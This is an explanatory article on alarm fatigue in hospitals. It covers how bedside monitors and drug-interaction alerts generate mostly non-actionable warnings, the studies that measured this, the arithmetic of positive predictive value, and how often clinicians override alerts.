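# Alarm fatigue from hospital monitors and clinical decision support alerts

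## Alarms, alerts and the meaning of alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue is a decline in appropriate responses to alarms or alerts, which researchers attribute to exposure to too many of them, or to too many irrelevant ones. Hospital staff experience it with two kinds of system. Bedside physiologic monitors track a patient's heart rhythm, oxygen saturation, breathing and blood pressure, and sound an alarm when a reading crosses a set limit. Clinical decision support (software that gives clinicians warnings or advice about a particular patient, usually inside the electronic health record) shows an alert, most often while someone is ordering a drug or a test. *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), treats the two as one problem, in which most warnings are clinically inconsequential and clinicians should ignore them, but clinicians then ignore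 the critical ones as well.

### A nurse and a doctor

A nurse on the general ward of a children's hospital might be looking after four patients, two of them on monitors. While the nurse is measuring out a medicine in one child's room, a phone buzzes with a text giving another child's room number and the word "monitor". The nurse can't tell from the text whether that child has stopped breathing or kicked off a sensor.

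The scene is invented, but its arrangements are those of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, where Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses for *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*. Ward nurses there typically had two to four patients each. The monitor sounded in the room, and most alarms about a patient's condition also sent the bare text message to the nurse's phone. No technician screened the alarms centrally. The nurse needed a physician's order to change limits that did not suit a particular child.

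To answer the alarm, the nurse has to stop one task and walk to another room, or at least to its window. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets international standards for electrical equipment, defines alarm priorities by how much they should disrupt work. Under the IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2020), a high-priority alarm means that the person responsible should interrupt current work, a medium-priority alarm means that they should re-plan it, and a low-priority alarm means that they should plan to deal with the alarm later. "Your attention gets chopped up, and you can't complete a full workflow," a senior nurse told the interviewers in *Digital Gaze and Vicarious Trauma Among Intensive Care Unit Nurses* (2026). A review, *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* (2020), cites earlier work that found intensive care nurses spend 35% of their working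 time reacting to alarms.

Nurses do ration their attention to alarms. In *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (2017), a survey of 56 nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit, only 23% reported going straight to the room when a critical alarm sounds. Instead, nurses first look at a handheld device and consider what they know about the infant.

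A patient on a surgical ward who has been getting injections of low-molecular-weight heparin, a blood thinner, may go home on a blood-thinning tablet instead. When the doctor orders the tablet to start the next day, a box may appear on the screen warning that the two drugs together can cause serious bleeding. The doctor already knows this and is replacing one drug with the other, with the last injection due that night. The box stays on the screen until the doctor withdraws the order or continues with it, perhaps after picking a reason from a list.

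This is a drug-drug interaction (DDI) alert, and this pair of drugs often triggers one. The pair accounted for 49.8% of all "very severe" alerts at the large teaching hospital in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (2022). The study attributed false positives partly to a screening interval so broad that drugs could trigger an alert without overlapping.

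The doctor does not have to walk anywhere to respond to an alert, but responding mostly takes time and breaks a train of thought, and it can take longer than it seems. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* (2023) measured an interruptive alert, meaning one that the clinician must answer or dismiss before work can continue, in cancer clinics. Staff spent an average of 53 seconds per visit completing a smoking questionnaire when it popped up and 52 seconds per visit postponing it, so postponing it saved almost no time. Non-interruptive alerts, which wait until someone opens them, take less time. In *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* (2019), primary care doctors who did not go on to the patient's record kept such an alert open for a median of 15 seconds.

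Drug alerts also recur. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) found that primary care clinicians in a New York network typically received about 1,000 drug alerts a year, and nearly a third were repeats for the same patient. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, and one compared the work to "whack-a-mole".

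### How an alarm differs from an alert

An alarm is a sound, light or message from a medical device about something happening now to the patient or the device, regardless of what the nurse is doing. An alert is a warning from hospital software. A prescribing alert concerns an order the doctor is about to place, and appears when the doctor can most easily change it.

This affects what researchers can observe. A doctor has to click to answer an interruptive alert, even without paying attention to it, and the software logs the click. A nurse who does not respond to an alarm leaves no such record, and the reading may return to within its limits before anyone arrives. Bonafide and colleagues had to mount up to six cameras in a patient's room to time the responses. Research on alerts therefore tends to count clicks, while research on alarms, when it measures behavior at all, has to time how long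 staff take to respond.

Terminology varies across the field. The IEC uses "alert" to cover both device alarms and advisory messages, and AHRQ applies "alert fatigue" to bedside monitors as well as prescribing software.

### Why "false alarm" is ambiguous

A monitor can sound a clearly false alarm when a patient rolls over and disturbs the chest electrodes. The trace can then look like ventricular fibrillation, a lethal rhythm in which the heart pumps no blood, which triggers the monitor's most urgent alarm. Bitan, O'Connor and colleagues (2012) give this example in *Correlating data from different sensors to increase the positive predictive value* and note that another sensor may be detecting a pulse at the same moment, which would be impossible if the alarm were right.

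If a baby's heart rate climbs above the limit during hard crying, the alarm is correct in one sense, because the monitor has measured the rate accurately. Some people would also call this a false alarm, because the baby may need comforting but doesn't need treatment.

Bonafide and colleagues avoided the words "true" and "false" for this reason and used two separate tests. A valid alarm correctly identifies the patient's physiological state. An actionable alarm is a valid alarm that leads to a clinical intervention or a bedside consultation with another clinician, or that should have led to one but was unwitnessed or misinterpreted. Without that last condition, alarms for emergencies that staff missed would count as non-actionable. The non-actionable alarms are invalid alarms, technical alarms about the equipment, and valid alarms that require no intervention or consultation.

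On the general ward in Philadelphia, 87.2% of the 266 heart-rate alarms were valid, but none were actionable. Only 24.4% of the oxygen-saturation alarms on the same ward were valid. Better sensors might help with the oxygen alarms. They would do very little about the heart-rate alarms, which were mostly correct already, so changing the alarm limits is more promising there.

Published figures often combine false alarms with clinically insignificant ones. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* reports that 85–99% of alarms are "false or clinically insignificant", so the range doesn't show how many were false. The IEC definition of a "true positive" also includes alarms triggered by a valid event in the equipment, so an alarm for a detached lead counts as true even if the patient is well.

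The definition of "actionable" is not quite settled either. Under the IEC standard, an alarm is clinically actionable if a panel of experts would agree that someone must act to prevent harm within the time that the alarm's priority implies. Assessing the patient or correcting a badly set limit can count as acting. If a nurse only looks at the child and leaves, the alarm may therefore have been actionable under the IEC definition but not under the Philadelphia one. The IEC definition is stricter about urgency, so a high-priority alarm for something that can wait is non-actionable. An alarm for a condition that the nurse already knows about is also non-actionable. Percentages from studies that use different definitions are not directly comparable.

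The same distinction applies to prescribing. The blood-thinner alert was correct, because both drugs were on the patient's record and the combination is dangerous, but it required no action because the doctor had already dealt with the danger. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* (2022) found that only one interaction alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. The rest concerned problems that doctors were already handling, or were not relevant to the patient.

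### Overrides

An override is a decision to continue with an order despite an alert. Researchers usually identify overrides by checking the log to see whether the order changed, and the number they count depends on the exact rule they use. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (2022) also counted as overrides cases in which a doctor withdrew a prescription and then entered the identical one for the same patient within 48 hours. An earlier study by the same group had missed these cases.

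An override can be correct, as it is for the doctor who continues with the tablet despite a severe alert. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) examined 496 overrides of interaction alerts in primary care and found that the most common reason was "will monitor as recommended", at 43.9%. A doctor who does monitor the patient has followed the alert's advice, even though the log records an override. Reviewers in that study judged 158 of the 496 overrides inappropriate, a little under a third, and some of those exposed patients to serious risks such as seizures or sharp falls in blood pressure.

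That proportion does not generalize. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that the share of appropriate overrides for interaction alerts ranged from 0% to 95%. The hospitals had different alerts switched on, and each research team wrote its own criteria for an appropriate override. An override rate is therefore little help in judging whether doctors are making mistakes unless someone has reviewed the cases behind it.

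### Positive predictive value

Even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms, and the reason is arithmetic. Three quantities determine the result. Sensitivity is the share of real events that the detector catches. Specificity is the share of non-events on which it correctly stays silent. Prevalence is how often the event is present when the detector checks. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alarms that are right, and Altman and Bland (1994), in *Diagnostic tests 2*, give the formula:

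PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

If a detector has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and the condition is present in 1 of every 200 checks, then 0.95 × 0.005, or 0.475%, of checks produce a true alarm and 0.05 × 0.995, or 4.975%, produce a false one. In total, 5.45% of checks produce an alarm, and only about 8.7% of those alarms (0.475 / 5.45) are correct.

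If a condition is present in 100 of 20,000 checks, a detector that catches 95 of those cases and sounds falsely on 5% of the other 19,900 checks will produce 95 true alarms and 995 false ones. When an event is rare, most alarms for it will be false even with a good detector, because a small error rate applies to a large number of uneventful checks.

Raising this detector's sensitivity to 100% would increase the value only to 9.1%, while raising its specificity from 95% to 99% would increase it to about 32%. But the simplest way to raise specificity is to set the alarm limit further from normal, which often makes the alarm sound later or miss some events.

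Positive predictive value also depends as much on the setting as on the device. Altman and Bland give the example of a liver scan whose positive results were correct 88% of the time in a group where three quarters of the patients had abnormal livers. If only a quarter had abnormal livers, the figure for the same scan would be 45%.

Bitan and colleagues encountered the rare-event problem in a ten-bed heart surgery unit, where they programmed monitors to detect tamponade, in which pressure around the heart prevents it from filling. The alarm sounded only when four different measurements agreed. It sounded 24 times during the study and was right once, a PPV of 4%. An alarm on the same monitors for a fast heart rhythm with low blood pressure, a far more frequent event in that unit, was right about four times in five. Faulty pressure readings also contributed to the low PPV by setting off most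 of the false tamponade alarms, and one true case is too few for a reliable percentage.

The formula works for either meaning of "right". PPV is the share of valid alarms if the condition is a physiological state, and the share of actionable alarms if the condition is a need for someone to act. The actionable share can only be the same or lower. Unlike in the worked example, a real monitor's checks are not independent, so one loose sensor can set off a long run of false alarms in a single patient.

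An alarm with a PPV of 8.7% is still informative, because it raises the probability that something is wrong about seventeenfold, from 0.5%. Yet a nurse who assumes that any given alarm is false will be right more than nine times in ten, and acting on that assumption every time will mean missing all 95 real events that the detector caught.

### What counts as fatigue

The word "appropriate" matters in the definition of alarm fatigue because clinicians show fatigue only if their responses get worse when a good response is needed. A doctor who reads an irrelevant alert and dismisses it is not showing fatigue. Neither is a nurse who finishes giving a medicine because another child's alarm is clearly caused by a loose sensor.

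The other is "attribute". A nurse may answer late because of desensitization, or because two patients needed help at once. The IEC defines alarm fatigue as a situation in which frequent signals desensitize the person receiving them, and an "alarm flood" as one in which people receive more signals than they can manage properly. A flood can cause fatigue, but it can also delay a nurse who is not desensitized. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, propose a broader definition that includes sensory overload and emotional strain along with reduced responsiveness. Researchers also disagree about how to measure alarm fatigue. The 32 publications that Michels and colleagues reviewed used 27 different methods, from questionnaires to response times.

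## How bedside monitors produce alarms and how few need action

### From sensor to sound

A bedside monitor starts by recording waveforms. Electrodes on the chest record the heart's electrical activity as an electrocardiogram (ECG). A clip on the finger shines light through the tissue to track the pulse and blood oxygen, and in some of the sickest patients a line in an artery measures blood pressure directly. In the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) study reported in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014), the monitors sampled the ECG 240 times a second and the oxygen signal 60 times a second.

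The monitor then computes numbers from the waveforms. It detects QRS complexes, the tall spikes that appear on the ECG each time the heart's main pumping chambers (the ventricles) contract, and calculates heart rate from the time between them. It usually estimates breathing from the same chest electrodes, because the electrical resistance of the chest changes as the lungs fill. Errors at this stage can cause false alarms even when the alarm limits are sensible. If the software misses every second spike, for example, it computes half the true heart rate and triggers a low-heart-rate alarm.

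A limit alarm goes off when a measurement such as oxygen saturation stays above its high limit or below its low limit for a few seconds. Arrhythmia alarms come from software that classifies the pattern of heartbeats. Six or more beats in a row that start in the ventricles, at 100 a minute or faster, count as ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can be lethal. Five or six seconds without a QRS complex count as asystole, meaning that the heart has stopped.

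Technical alarms indicate a problem with the equipment, such as a loose electrode, a failed sensor, or a signal too noisy to read. Some matter a great deal. On the UCSF monitors, prolonged noise triggered an "Arrhythmia Suspend" alarm, and the monitor detected no abnormal rhythms, even lethal ones, until the noise cleared.

Most monitors check each reading separately. Keller, Diefes and colleagues (2011) point out in *Why Clinical Alarms Are a 'Top Ten' Hazard* that a typical alarm goes off when one reading reaches its limit, regardless of how the pulse, ECG heart rate and oxygen saturation relate to one another.

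Each alarm also has a priority, which determines its sound. At UCSF, a crisis alarm gave three beeps over and over, a warning two and an advisory one, while a "message" was only text on the screen. Serious technical faults produced a continuous foghorn tone. Alarms for the most dangerous rhythms, such as asystole, latch, meaning they keep sounding until someone silences them, even if the cause has gone. A patient brushing their teeth can set one off, and a clinician then has to silence it.

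The manufacturer supplies default limits and priorities, and hospitals can change many of them. UCSF had downgraded the alarm for three to five ventricular beats in a row from crisis to advisory. But it had added sound to the alarms for atrial fibrillation, pauses in the heartbeat, breathing rate and accelerated ventricular rhythm (a run of ventricular beats at 50 to 100 a minute), all of which were silent text messages by default. It had also lowered the upper heart-rate limit from 150 to 130 beats a minute.

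### A month of alarms in five intensive care units

Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm for all 461 patients in UCSF's five adult intensive care units, which had 77 beds, during the 31 days of March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms: 1,154,201 for arrhythmias, 612,927 for readings outside their limits and 791,632 for technical problems. About 15% of these alarms (381,560) made a sound, which came to 187 audible alarms per bed per day, or roughly one every eight minutes.

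The published figure of 187 audible alarms per bed per day counts only occupied beds. Patients occupied an average of 65.9 of the 77 beds over the 31 days, and dividing the alarms by all 77 beds would give 160. The rate per occupied bed is more useful for understanding what a patient or nurse hears. A hospital that divides by all its beds will report a lower rate than UCSF even if its occupied beds produce just as many alarms.

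With silent alarms included, the count rises to about 1,250 per occupied bed per day. Drew and colleagues recorded these too because nurses see the text on the screen and have to decide whether it needs a response.

Four nurse scientists then judged whether 12,671 arrhythmia alarms were true. The alarms were of six kinds, all of which the hospital considered important enough to sound. For each alarm, the annotator looked at ten seconds of all seven ECG leads (views of the heart's electrical activity from different combinations of electrodes) and then at any other waveforms the monitor had stored, such as arterial pressure and oxygen.

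Under a written protocol, an asystole alarm was true if arterial pressure fell to near zero at the same moment, or if the medical record documented a cardiac arrest at that time. It was false if any lead still showed a QRS complex, if arterial pressure did not drop, or if a clean oxygen signal kept pulsing at the patient's usual rate. It was also false if it lasted more than a minute and the record contained no sign that anyone had recognized an emergency. This last rule depends on staff having noticed and charted the event.

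To test consistency, pairs of annotators rated the same 300 randomly chosen alarms. They agreed on 95% of them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The lead investigator settled the disagreements. In the full set, 15 alarms remained impossible to classify.

| Alarm | What sets it off | Alarms | Patients | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asystole | No QRS complex for about 5–6 seconds | 792 | 113 | 67.0% |
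| Ventricular fibrillation | Coarse waves with no QRS complexes | 158 | 19 | 32.3% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | 6 or more ventricular beats in a row at 100 a minute or faster | 3,861 | 183 | 86.8% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | 6 or more ventricular beats at 50–100 a minute | 4,361 | 99 | 94.8% |
| Pause | No QRS complex for 3 seconds | 2,239 | 140 | 87.7% |
| Ventricular bradycardia | 3 or more ventricular beats in a row at 50 a minute or slower | 1,260 | 39 | 96.7% |
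| All six | | 12,671 | 250 | 88.8% |

The 88.8% false-alarm figure covers only the 12,671 annotated alarms, which were all arrhythmia alarms and made up about 3.3% of the audible ones, so it is not the false-alarm rate of the monitors as a whole. The hospital's alarm settings also affected the figure, because more than half of the annotated alarms were for pauses or accelerated ventricular rhythm and would have been silent under the factory settings.

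Drew and colleagues could not count emergencies that the monitors missed. They doubt the monitors missed any lethal ones, because multiple alarms preceded all 17 cardiac and respiratory arrests that month.

### What set the alarms off

The clearest example of unsuitable settings was a patient with persistent atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm in the heart's upper chambers. The patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats per minute, just over the alarm limit of 130. Nobody raised the limit or switched the atrial fibrillation alarm to silent text. Over a six-day stay, the monitor generated 15,433 alarms for a high heart rate and 15,296 for atrial fibrillation, and the patient averaged 211 alarms an hour. Both kinds were audible by default in these units, though few would have sounded at the factory settings. As a result, the patient probably accounted for about 8% of all audible alarms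 in the five units that month.

The monitor appears to have measured this patient correctly. An alarm is useful when atrial fibrillation starts, because the patient may need prompt treatment, and again when it ends, because clinicians should then check for a stroke or another blocked artery. The thousands of alarms in between were for a condition the staff already knew the patient had.

Other alarms came from heartbeats that the software failed to count. Under the US standard, a cardiac monitor should not count any spike smaller than 0.15 millivolts, so that it doesn't mistake the small waves from the upper chambers for heartbeats if the ventricles stop. Manufacturers choose higher thresholds, such as 0.5 millivolts, and may require a spike of that size in more than one lead. Some patients have smaller spikes because of conditions such as severe obesity or fluid around the heart. The monitor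 then misses real beats and reports a pause, a slow rhythm or a stopped heart.

One such patient produced 5,725 of the 12,671 annotated alarms. The patient's heartbeat spikes, called QRS complexes, were small in the six limb leads but large enough in the chest lead that software using every lead could have counted the beats. Across patients, Drew and colleagues found a visible QRS complex in at least one lead in 91% of the false asystole alarms and 94% of the false pause alarms.

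Monitors can also misread heartbeats that make a broad spike on the ECG. Beats that start in the ventricles look this way because they spread slowly. Ordinary beats also look this way in patients with bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical pathways, and so do beats from a ventricular pacemaker. The software can mistake either for a ventricular rhythm, which was a common reason for false alarms about accelerated ventricular rhythm. The monitors had a mode for detecting a pacemaker's pulses, but staff had to switch it on and had done so for only a third of the patients with pacemakers.

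Patient movement can also cause false alarms. In one example from Drew and colleagues, six of the seven leads seem to show a dangerous fast rhythm while the seventh shows a normal heartbeat. They think the patient was right-handed and doing something like brushing their teeth. The bedside screen showed only two leads, and the seventh was not one of them, so even a nurse who studied the screen would probably have misread the rhythm.

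However, the annotators rated the signal as poor in only 8.5% of all the alarms and 9.3% of the false ones. They rated it as good in 74.9% of all the alarms. Drew and colleagues still attribute many false alarms to brief movement in an otherwise good recording, which fresh electrodes would not prevent. The ratings may therefore understate how much movement matters.

Breathing alarms may have been a bigger problem than any of these, but the study did not test their accuracy. The five units had 161,931 alarms for breathing rate or apnea (an interruption in breathing), about 79 per occupied bed per day. UCSF had set both types to sound by default, and if nurses left those settings unchanged, breathing alarms made up around 42% of all audible alarms. While checking arrhythmia alarms, the annotators often noticed a flat breathing trace in patients known to be breathing adequately. For one patient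 on a ventilator, the monitor displayed a rate of four breaths a minute.

Many alarms are for real events that end by themselves. Of the 502 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, 334 came from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Among the other 168, 25 episodes lasted ten seconds or more, and 12 lasted thirty seconds, the point at which guidelines call for treatment in hospital. All 12 were cardiac arrests, in six patients, five of whom died.

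Excluding the 334 alarms from the patient with the implanted device, about one in 300 ventricular tachycardia alarms met the guideline for treatment. A nurse can't identify that alarm when it sounds, because a harmless run of eight beats triggers the same alarm as the first eight beats of a cardiac arrest.

One of the five units also used ST-segment alarms, which sound when part of the ECG shifts in a way that can mean the heart muscle is short of oxygen. A real shortage shifts the trace for at least a minute. Only 9% of the unit's 6,196 ST alarms lasted that long, and 80% ended within thirty seconds. Earlier work by Drew's group found that the most common cause of false ST alarms is a change in the patient's position.

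The most common alarms were for premature ventricular contractions, which are extra heartbeats. They accounted for 854,901 alarms, a third of the month's total. When hospitals began monitoring hearts in the late 1960s, doctors believed that these beats led to lethal rhythms, and coronary care nurses had standing orders to treat them with drugs. In 1989 the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial linked the drugs to more deaths than placebo, and doctors abandoned the treatment. But monitors still detect the beats, which UCSF displayed as silent text. Detecting them is still useful in one case, because in a patient who has started certain drugs they can be an early sign of a lethal rhythm.

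### A few patients produce most of the alarms

The patient with small spikes produced 45% of the annotated alarms at UCSF, while 211 of the 461 patients produced none. The false-alarm rate was also high among the other patients, at about 80% even if we assume that all 5,725 of that patient's alarms were false.

Ordinary wards show a similar imbalance. In *Physiologic Monitoring Alarm Load on Medical/Surgical Floors of a Community Hospital*, Gross, Dahl and Nielsen (2011) analyzed the alarms of 4,104 patients in an Arizona hospital with monitors on all 79 of its general medical and surgical beds. The average was 95.6 alarms per patient per day, but the median was 34.2. For the most critical alarms, the average was 16.1 and the median was 4.4. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) reported an average of 371 pulse-rate alarms per baby in a Kenyan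 newborn unit over the whole monitoring period, and a median of 199.

The average number of alarms per patient is therefore a poor guide to a typical patient, and the number a nurse hears in a shift can depend heavily on which patients are on the unit. The imbalance also makes it hard to test changes by comparing one month's alarm count with a later one, because a large drop may be due only to one patient's discharge.

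### How many alarms need action

A true alarm may still need no response. Drew and colleagues mostly tested whether alarms were true, except in their work on brief events. In observational studies of hospital monitors published between 1980 and early 2015, the share of alarms that were actionable ranged from under 1% to 36%. In *Most Alarms Are Not Clinically Relevant*, the American Association of Critical-Care Nurses (AACN) describes a review of intensive care studies from 1986 to 2015. Most of those studies found that 5% to 13% of alarms were clinically relevant, but they defined "relevant" differently.

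Publications from the past two years have not narrowed the range. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (2025) states that less than 23% of intensive care alarms are actionable. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026) states that roughly 72% to 99% of alarms were non-actionable or irrelevant in earlier studies, and up to 94% in newer reviews. Both papers cite previous work for these figures, so their rough agreement with the older figures is not new evidence.

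Newer counts don't directly measure how many alarms needed action. The Kenyan study recorded 565,413 pulse oximeter alarms and found that 87% lasted thirty seconds or less. The study interprets this as a sign that many were unwarranted, which is plausible, but an alarm can also be short because a nurse dealt with the problem quickly. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (2025) counted 396,011 alarms over two months in three Swedish emergency departments, and 85% of them were technical.

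Much of the variation comes from definitions. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites Lawless's count of 2,176 alarms, in which 68% were false, 26% resulted from staff handling and 5% were significant. The share of false alarms is therefore 68%, but the share that didn't matter is about 94%, because it also includes the alarms that staff set off.

At the Arizona hospital, reviewers checked 2,218 alarms from 30 patients and asked only whether the event had really happened. By that test, 63% of the high-priority alarms were true, including all 265 for a fast heart rate. (Two of the three authors worked for Philips, which made the monitors.) The nurses who watched the monitors from a remote center saw only critical alarms and equipment warnings. In a separate observation of their work, only 20% of the interruptions from monitors were true, clinically meaningful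 and followed by an intervention.

Even that 20% depends on a generous definition of an intervention, which included asking someone to check an electrode. The Philadelphia researchers classed every technical alarm as non-actionable, including the kind of loose-electrode alarm that could count toward the 20% in the Arizona study.

In Arizona, only 34% of the critical alarms, for events such as apnea and lethal rhythms, were true. This was a smaller share than for the high-priority alarms, as one would expect for events that are rare on an ordinary ward.

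The figure also varies by ward, because sicker patients have more real emergencies. According to ECRI, a US patient-safety organization, the Philadelphia video project classed 99.0% of alarms on the general ward as false, compared with 86.7% in a second unit. "False" must mean non-actionable here, because many of the general ward's heart-rate alarms were valid.

The number of alarms varies between units too. *Detecting False Alarms* cites counts of 350 and 771 per bed per day at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, well above the 187 at UCSF. Drew and colleagues compare their own figure with 48 from MIMIC II, a research database of intensive care patients. They attribute the difference to the MIMIC II patients, who all had a pressure line in an artery. Such patients are usually sedated, so they move less and set off fewer alarms. The two groups also used monitors from different manufacturers.

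### Where "85 to 99 percent" comes from

The Joint Commission's *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013), a safety notice from the body that accredits most US hospitals, reports that an estimated 85 to 99 percent of alarm signals "do not require clinical intervention". This range recurs throughout the literature, usually without any mention of wards or definitions. The notice contains no supporting data, but its footnote cites *Alarms Pose Challenges to Healthcare Facilities*, an article in the spring 2011 issue of *Horizons*, a magazine of the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI).

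The same numbers appear elsewhere in that issue, in a roundtable discussion titled *Alarm Safety* (AAMI, 2011). Linda Talley, a nursing executive at Children's National Medical Center in Washington, spoke of "an 85% to 99% false positive rate on alarms". She credited "the literature" and her own hospital's experience but named no study. The Joint Commission's footnote cites a different article, so Talley may not have been its source, but the citation still leads to a trade magazine that printed the range as a speaker's estimate.

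Talley used the range to describe false positives. It was already doubtful as a general statement about false alarms when it was printed, because the Arizona study in the same issue found that most high-priority alarms were true. Two years later the Joint Commission applied the range to alarms that need no intervention, a much broader category.

The wording has kept changing since. *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (2026) attributes to the Joint Commission the claim that 85% to 99% of alarms in an intensive care unit are "clinically insignificant", although the Commission's notice was about hospitals as a whole. *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine* (2022) gives a range of 72% to 99%, and *Detecting False Alarms* gives 80% to 99%. Both ranges combine false alarms with clinically unimportant ones.

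In many units, roughly 85 to 99 percent of alarms need no action. The share is lower in some units, for example 64 percent.

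## How drug-interaction alerts are produced and how often they are overridden

Interaction checking is common in hospitals partly because it is easy to install. Companies sell ready-made knowledge bases that list drug pairs with severity ratings and advice. The US government also made interaction checking a condition of its subsidies for electronic health records. In *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) point out that the evidence for interaction checking was weaker than for some other prescribing aids, such as software that adjusts doses for patients with poor kidney function.

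### From an order to an alert

Suppose a patient takes the cholesterol drug simvastatin and four other medicines, and a doctor orders clarithromycin, an antibiotic. The software pairs clarithromycin with each medicine on the patient's current list and looks up the five pairs in the knowledge base. It finds an entry for only one pair, clarithromycin with simvastatin, which can make muscle tissue break down and injure the kidneys. The entry's severity rating determines whether the doctor sees an interruptive alert, a quieter notice or nothing at all.

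An entry can cover whole classes of drugs. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a system at University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium in which one entry matches any factor Xa inhibitor (a type of blood-thinning tablet) with any other blood thinner. Alerts there show the two drugs, the severity level and the possible consequences. Doctors have to press a "more information" button to read about the mechanism, management options or evidence. Only 15.6% of the doctors who answered a survey had looked at that information in the previous three months.

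The number of possible drug pairs grows much faster than the number of drugs a patient takes. A patient on n drugs has n(n − 1)/2 different pairs, which is 10 pairs for 5 drugs, 45 for 10, and 190 for 20. If 2% of pairs were in the knowledge base (an invented figure), the patient on 10 drugs would have about one match on average and the patient on 20 would have about four. Doctors caring for the sickest patients, who take the most drugs, can therefore expect a disproportionate share of the alerts.

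### What a simple lookup ignores

A basic lookup needs only the names of two drugs and a rule for deciding which drugs are current, but that rule can cause many unnecessary alerts. Leuven's software searched for interacting drugs within seven days before and after a new prescription, so correct switches between blood thinners triggered many of its alerts. Such switches also triggered alerts in intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, where the software treated a blood thinner that the doctor was stopping as still active. The hours between doses can matter too. Calcium can reduce the absorption of levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, but only if the patient takes the two close together.

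Some interactions depend on the dose. Guidelines allow simvastatin alongside certain other drugs up to a set dose, but the Boston alerts often did not account for that limit. The route also matters, because a cream or an eye drop puts much less of a drug into the blood than a tablet. When researchers reviewed overrides in Boston primary care for *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, they accepted any that involved drugs for the skin, eyes or ears.

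Laboratory and ECG results are probably the most important data that the alerts leave out. Many drugs lengthen the QT interval, the time on the ECG from the start of the ventricles' electrical activity to the end of their recovery, and a very long interval can lead to a lethal heart rhythm. Pairs of QT-prolonging drugs accounted for 31.8% of Leuven's "very severe" alerts, and the software showed them even when a recent ECG was normal. Wright and colleagues recommend that these alerts use the latest QTc, which is the QT interval corrected for heart rate, and that alerts about the blood thinner warfarin use the latest INR, a blood test that measures how slowly blood clots.

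A lookup also doesn't check whether the patient already takes both drugs without trouble. That is harder to fix, because the record may not list everything the patient has taken, and past tolerance doesn't guarantee future safety. This gap may matter less in some places than doctors' complaints suggest. In the Boston intensive care units, only about 2% of the interaction overrides that researchers reviewed involved continuing medicines from home.

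Checking drugs in pairs can miss danger as well as exaggerate it, because the risks of three or four mildly risky drugs can add up. Geneva University Hospitals therefore used a different method, which Simona, Lourenço and colleagues (2026) describe in *QT prolongation alerts lead to monitoring but rarely to therapeutic changes*. A commercial database gives each of about 1,800 substances a QT score from 0 to 3. The software adds up the scores of all the patient's prescribed drugs and interrupts the doctor with an alert if the total reaches 4. Amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug with a score of 3, and haloperidol, an antipsychotic with a score of 2, together trigger the alert.

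Adding scores solved one problem with checking drugs in pairs, but the Geneva software still counted drugs prescribed only for use when needed, such as an anti-nausea drug that the patient might never take. Of the 154 alerts that the researchers examined, 72 would not have appeared if the software had counted only regular medicines.

### How often clinicians override the alerts

O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in the preprint *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies of clinicians' responses to interaction alerts. They estimated an average override rate of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Rates in individual studies ranged more widely, from 55.4% to 95.7%, so the rate at a particular hospital may fall outside the confidence interval.

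An earlier review of 34 studies, *Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in Clinical Decision Support Systems* by Villa Zapata, Subbian and colleagues (2022), found override rates from 55% to 98%. The studies lasted from a few days to almost four years and differed in how they defined an override and how the alerts looked. They did not report which knowledge base produced the alerts.

The low end of the range depends partly on how researchers count overrides. Villa Zapata and colleagues list two studies of outpatients in Massachusetts that each analyzed 24,849 alerts, evidently the same ones. One counted 14,966 overrides (60%) and the other 13,766 (55%), so the difference must come from how the researchers processed the data. The lower count gives a rate of 55.4%, which matches the lowest rate in the review by O'Sullivan and colleagues.

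The review's highest rate, 95.7%, matches the result in *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides* by Edrees, Amato, Wong and colleagues (2020), in which clinicians overrode 15,318 of 16,011 alerts. Both extremes therefore seem to come from the same Boston hospital group. The low rate dates from 2009 to 2011, when the group's doctors used a record system built in-house and a committee had spent years removing unhelpful alerts. Brigham and Women's switched to a commercial system in 2015, and its alerts increased about fivefold. The two studies covered different drug pairs, and the later one included hospital inpatients, so the change in software can't account for the whole difference. Still, it seems unlikely that doctors in one hospital group became that much more careless in five years.

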